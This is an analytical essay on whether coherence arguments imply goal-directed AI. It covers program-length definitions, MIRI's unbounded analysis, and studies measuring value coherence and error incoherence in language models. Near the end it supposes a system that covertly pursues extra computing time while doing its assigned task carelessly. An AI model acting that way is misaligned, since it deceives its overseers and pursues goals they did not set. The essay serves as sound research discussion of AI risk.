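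Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker connection between coherence and goal-directedness. She calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence pushes agents towards this behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* combines this idea with Shah's point that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, and says that becoming more coherent may still tend to make an agent more goal-directed.

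For example, a robot might fill a warehouse in the morning and empty it in the afternoon. If it resolved this conflict in favour of filling, it would have a full warehouse every evening and look much more like an agent with a goal. But if its conflicting preferences were about which way to spin, resolving them would only make it spin more consistently. The force Grace describes therefore makes agents more goal-directed only if they already care to some extent about outcomes.

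One critic of Grace replied that stronger evidence of coherence would not help much, because a concept that applies to every agent cannot explain what goal-directedness is. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* tries to supply a narrower concept. Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses a connection, which he looks for in the length of programs.

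Suppose a robot moves around a square floor of 1,024 tiles, with four possible moves from each. If it makes an arbitrary fixed move on each tile, a list of its moves takes 2,048 bits. Writing the behaviour as a utility function in Shah's way is no shorter, because the function has to contain the same list. But if the robot heads for one particular tile from wherever it is, its goal is a much shorter description than the list, because ten bits are enough to name the tile and a short planning program can work out the moves.

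A short utility function doesn't by itself make a system goal-directed. A robot that always moves left has one, but "always move left" is at least as short and involves no goal. We have to compare the goal with the simplest other description of the behaviour. Program length depends on the programming language, as it does for AIXI's prior, but a short compiler could not account for a difference of about 2,000 bits. If something like this is right, whether an AI system is goal-directed depends on its behaviour, and the coherence theorems do not answer that question.

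### Unbounded analysis

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI also use ideal agents in a way that does not require real systems to behave like them. In what they call unbounded analysis, they first try to find a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, and only then look for one that can run on a real computer.

Their main example is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. But he also claimed that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move determines the reply. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer can finish that search, so Shannon also discussed programs that look only some way ahead and judge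 the resulting position, for instance by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas about efficient search before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

MIRI's researchers conclude that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what the problem is. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, so a faster machine would not have helped him. Real chess programs share the perfect player's method of looking ahead and comparing the results, but not the quality of its moves. AlphaZero, a learning program that uses a neural network to judge positions, still searches a tree.

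They hope to do the same for AI safety, where they think nobody can yet write a program that would behave well even on an impossibly large computer. In one of their problems, an agent wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly to see what it would do. But an agent has to be larger than any successor it simulates, so each generation would be smaller than the last. This failure makes the problem more precise, because it shows that an agent that wants a more capable successor must approve it by general reasoning, without knowing its every action.

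An unbounded analysis can also obscure the hardest part of a problem. Suppose a theorist defines an agent with a formula that calculates how its actions affect its surroundings, plus an unspecified term for how they affect its own hardware. Nobody could program this formula, although it looks complete. AIXI avoids this fault because its definition is complete, which also makes it clear that AIXI doesn't account for damage to itself. MIRI's researchers value AIXI partly for this reason.

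The method works best when the people who solve the idealized problem can build their solution into the real system, as chess programmers did. *MIRI's Approach* states that the institute concentrates on cases where smarter-than-human intelligence first appears in newly written software rather than in a copy of a human brain. Even in such software, a neural network may learn a method that nobody designed. An unbounded solution would then show what a good solution could look like, but not how the network works.

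Yudkowsky also defends ideals as standards. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, a character in a dialogue grants that exact Bayesian updating may be impossible on complex problems, but says the mathematics still describes the best update, just as a Carnot cycle describes an ideal engine that nobody can build. A perfect maximizer does resemble Carnot's engine in one respect, since both set an upper limit. No real engine is more efficient than Carnot's limit, and no agent can have a higher expected utility, by a given set of probabilities and utilities, than a perfect maximizer with the same ones. But Carnot's limit depends only on two temperatures, which anyone can measure, while the maximizer's depends on its probabilities and utilities, and people may disagree about which to use. We also can't tell from an upper limit how close a particular engine or agent will come to it.

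### Momentum or fitness

A deeper objection is that rationality may have no ideal form to study. Critics of MIRI's research have called its outlook "realism about rationality", which they explain by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as much, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism, its genes and its environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to resemble momentum, with one ideal way of making decisions and a right degree of belief for each body of evidence.

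If intelligence resembles fitness instead, extrapolating it may not lead to an ideal. Some organisms are fitter than others, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be. Imagining one that lives forever or has infinitely many offspring would hardly help anyone discover the theory of evolution. Similarly, some systems may be more intelligent than others even if there is no such thing as a perfectly rational one. Unlike Shah and Thornley, these critics deny that the series of increasingly intelligent systems has a limit.

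The same disagreement arises over inconsistency in people's own values. Some regard a contradiction in their moral preferences as an error, like believing that 51 is prime, and expect that a much larger mind would have to correct it. The critics answer that a much more intelligent mind could still have parts that conflict, as human minds do. There may also be no single correct way to enlarge a person's mind, and different ways might resolve the contradictions differently.

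Defenders of MIRI's research reply that they too think rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum. They argue that biologists gained much from the theory of evolution even though fitness has no simple formula, and that a similar theory of agents would be worth having. They add that much of their work is meant to make ideal rationality less demanding. Logical induction, for example, drops the requirement that an agent be certain of every theorem at the start, and describes how the agent's probabilities can improve.

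This is a sound defence of studying rationality, but it doesn't support the predictions. A biologist who understands natural selection does not predict that future animals will resemble a perfectly fit one. AIXI gives the critics some support, because it is precisely defined only once someone has chosen a reference machine, and different choices can produce completely different behaviour. But a perfect maximizer is well defined for a fixed set of probabilities and utilities, so the objection applies better to the idea that all intelligent systems approach the same ideal. The critic who introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" has since come to hold a view close to the one it describes.

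### Coherence in language models' choices

Researchers can test whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have coherent values or only repeat opinions. They collected each model's choices across diverse scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for them. They report that more capable models appear to have more coherent values.

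Suppose researchers ask a model to choose between every pair of 100 outcomes, for a total of 4,950 choices. If the model is perfectly consistent, 100 numbers can summarize all its choices. If it answers at random, it will often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. There are eight ways to answer the three questions about any three outcomes, and two of them are circular, so random answers would be circular for about a quarter of all sets of three. A real model's share can be anywhere from zero to above a quarter. Researchers can also test for the expected-utility property. If a model's choices give one outcome a utility of 0.2 and another 0.8, it should treat an even chance of either like an outcome with a utility of 0.5.

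Shah's construction doesn't make a positive result trivial, because the researchers decide in advance which outcomes the utilities describe, and a model could easily have failed. But the result concerns what the models say they prefer. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not act to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues go further and say the models' values may shape their decisions, and they warn that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control more autonomous systems.

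A rising trend in coherence also doesn't show where it will end. Suppose that, in four models of increasing size, 20, 12, 8 and 6 per cent of choices are inconsistent. Each improvement is half the one before, and if that pattern continued, inconsistency would level off at 4 per cent. Four other measurements might point to zero, but they would still describe only the models tested. Even if every model became perfectly consistent, two models could have opposite preferences. The trend supports Omohundro's expectation that systems become more coherent as they become more capable, at least over the range tested, but it cannot establish that they would all become the same ideal agent.

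It also matters whether the preferences belong to the model or to the test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys that measure how well language models represent different cultures. They identified three assumptions behind these surveys:

- Stability: the result is a property of the model, and doesn't depend on how the researchers designed the evaluation.
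- Extrapolability: a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

Khan and colleagues found serious weaknesses in this kind of survey, because a model's stated preferences can shift with the wording and format of the questions. They conclude that such evaluations need systematic checks, including deliberate attempts to break the results.

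They studied cultural values, and Mazeika and colleagues studied choices across many subjects, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other and could both be right about the same model. For example, a model might rank three outcomes A, B, C when the questions are multiple-choice and C, B, A when it has to write a short answer, while being perfectly consistent within each format. A utility function fitted to either set of answers would describe that set exactly and predict the reverse of the other. To show that a model has a single utility function, researchers would have to fit it in one format and use it to predict choices in another. The evidence would be stronger if the function also predicted what the model does in a task where nobody has asked about its preferences.

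### Systematic and random errors

Researchers can also look at how AI systems fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They measured this by separating two sources of error. Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. For squared errors,

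average error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / average error

Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 10, and three imaginary systems each try four times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

A system that reliably pursued the wrong answer would look like the one in the top row. In every task and frontier model they measured, Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that increasing size alone is unlikely to remove incoherence. Developers have released more capable models since the paper appeared in January 2026, so the results may not apply to current ones.

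The finding about length is surprising, because a steady drift should outgrow random errors that partly cancel. Suppose that at each step a system drifts by 0.1 in the same direction and also makes an independent random error with a variance of 1. After n steps, its squared bias is (0.1n)² and its variance is n, so variance makes up 91 per cent of the error after 10 steps but only 9 per cent after 1,000. If real systems erred only in this way, longer tasks would make their failures more systematic. Something must therefore magnify the random part, as when a chance mistake early in an argument sends all the later steps in a different direction. The link with length may also arise partly because models reason longest about the problems they are least able to solve.

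A model's errors can become more incoherent while getting smaller. If a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, its error-incoherence is 20 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8 has an error-incoherence of 80 per cent, although its total error is a tenth as large and its variance is also lower. A model can therefore obtain nearly as much value as a perfect maximizer while its few remaining failures look random.

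For the same reason, the result is compatible with the trend that Mazeika and colleagues report. They measured whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether its mistakes repeat. The *Hot Mess* results are more direct evidence against the prediction that advanced systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, but they don't rule it out. Error-incoherence measures variation in the outcome of the assigned task. A system whose only goal was something else, such as getting more computing time, might give careless and varied answers to the task, and its errors would then count as incoherent even if it pursued computing time with complete consistency.
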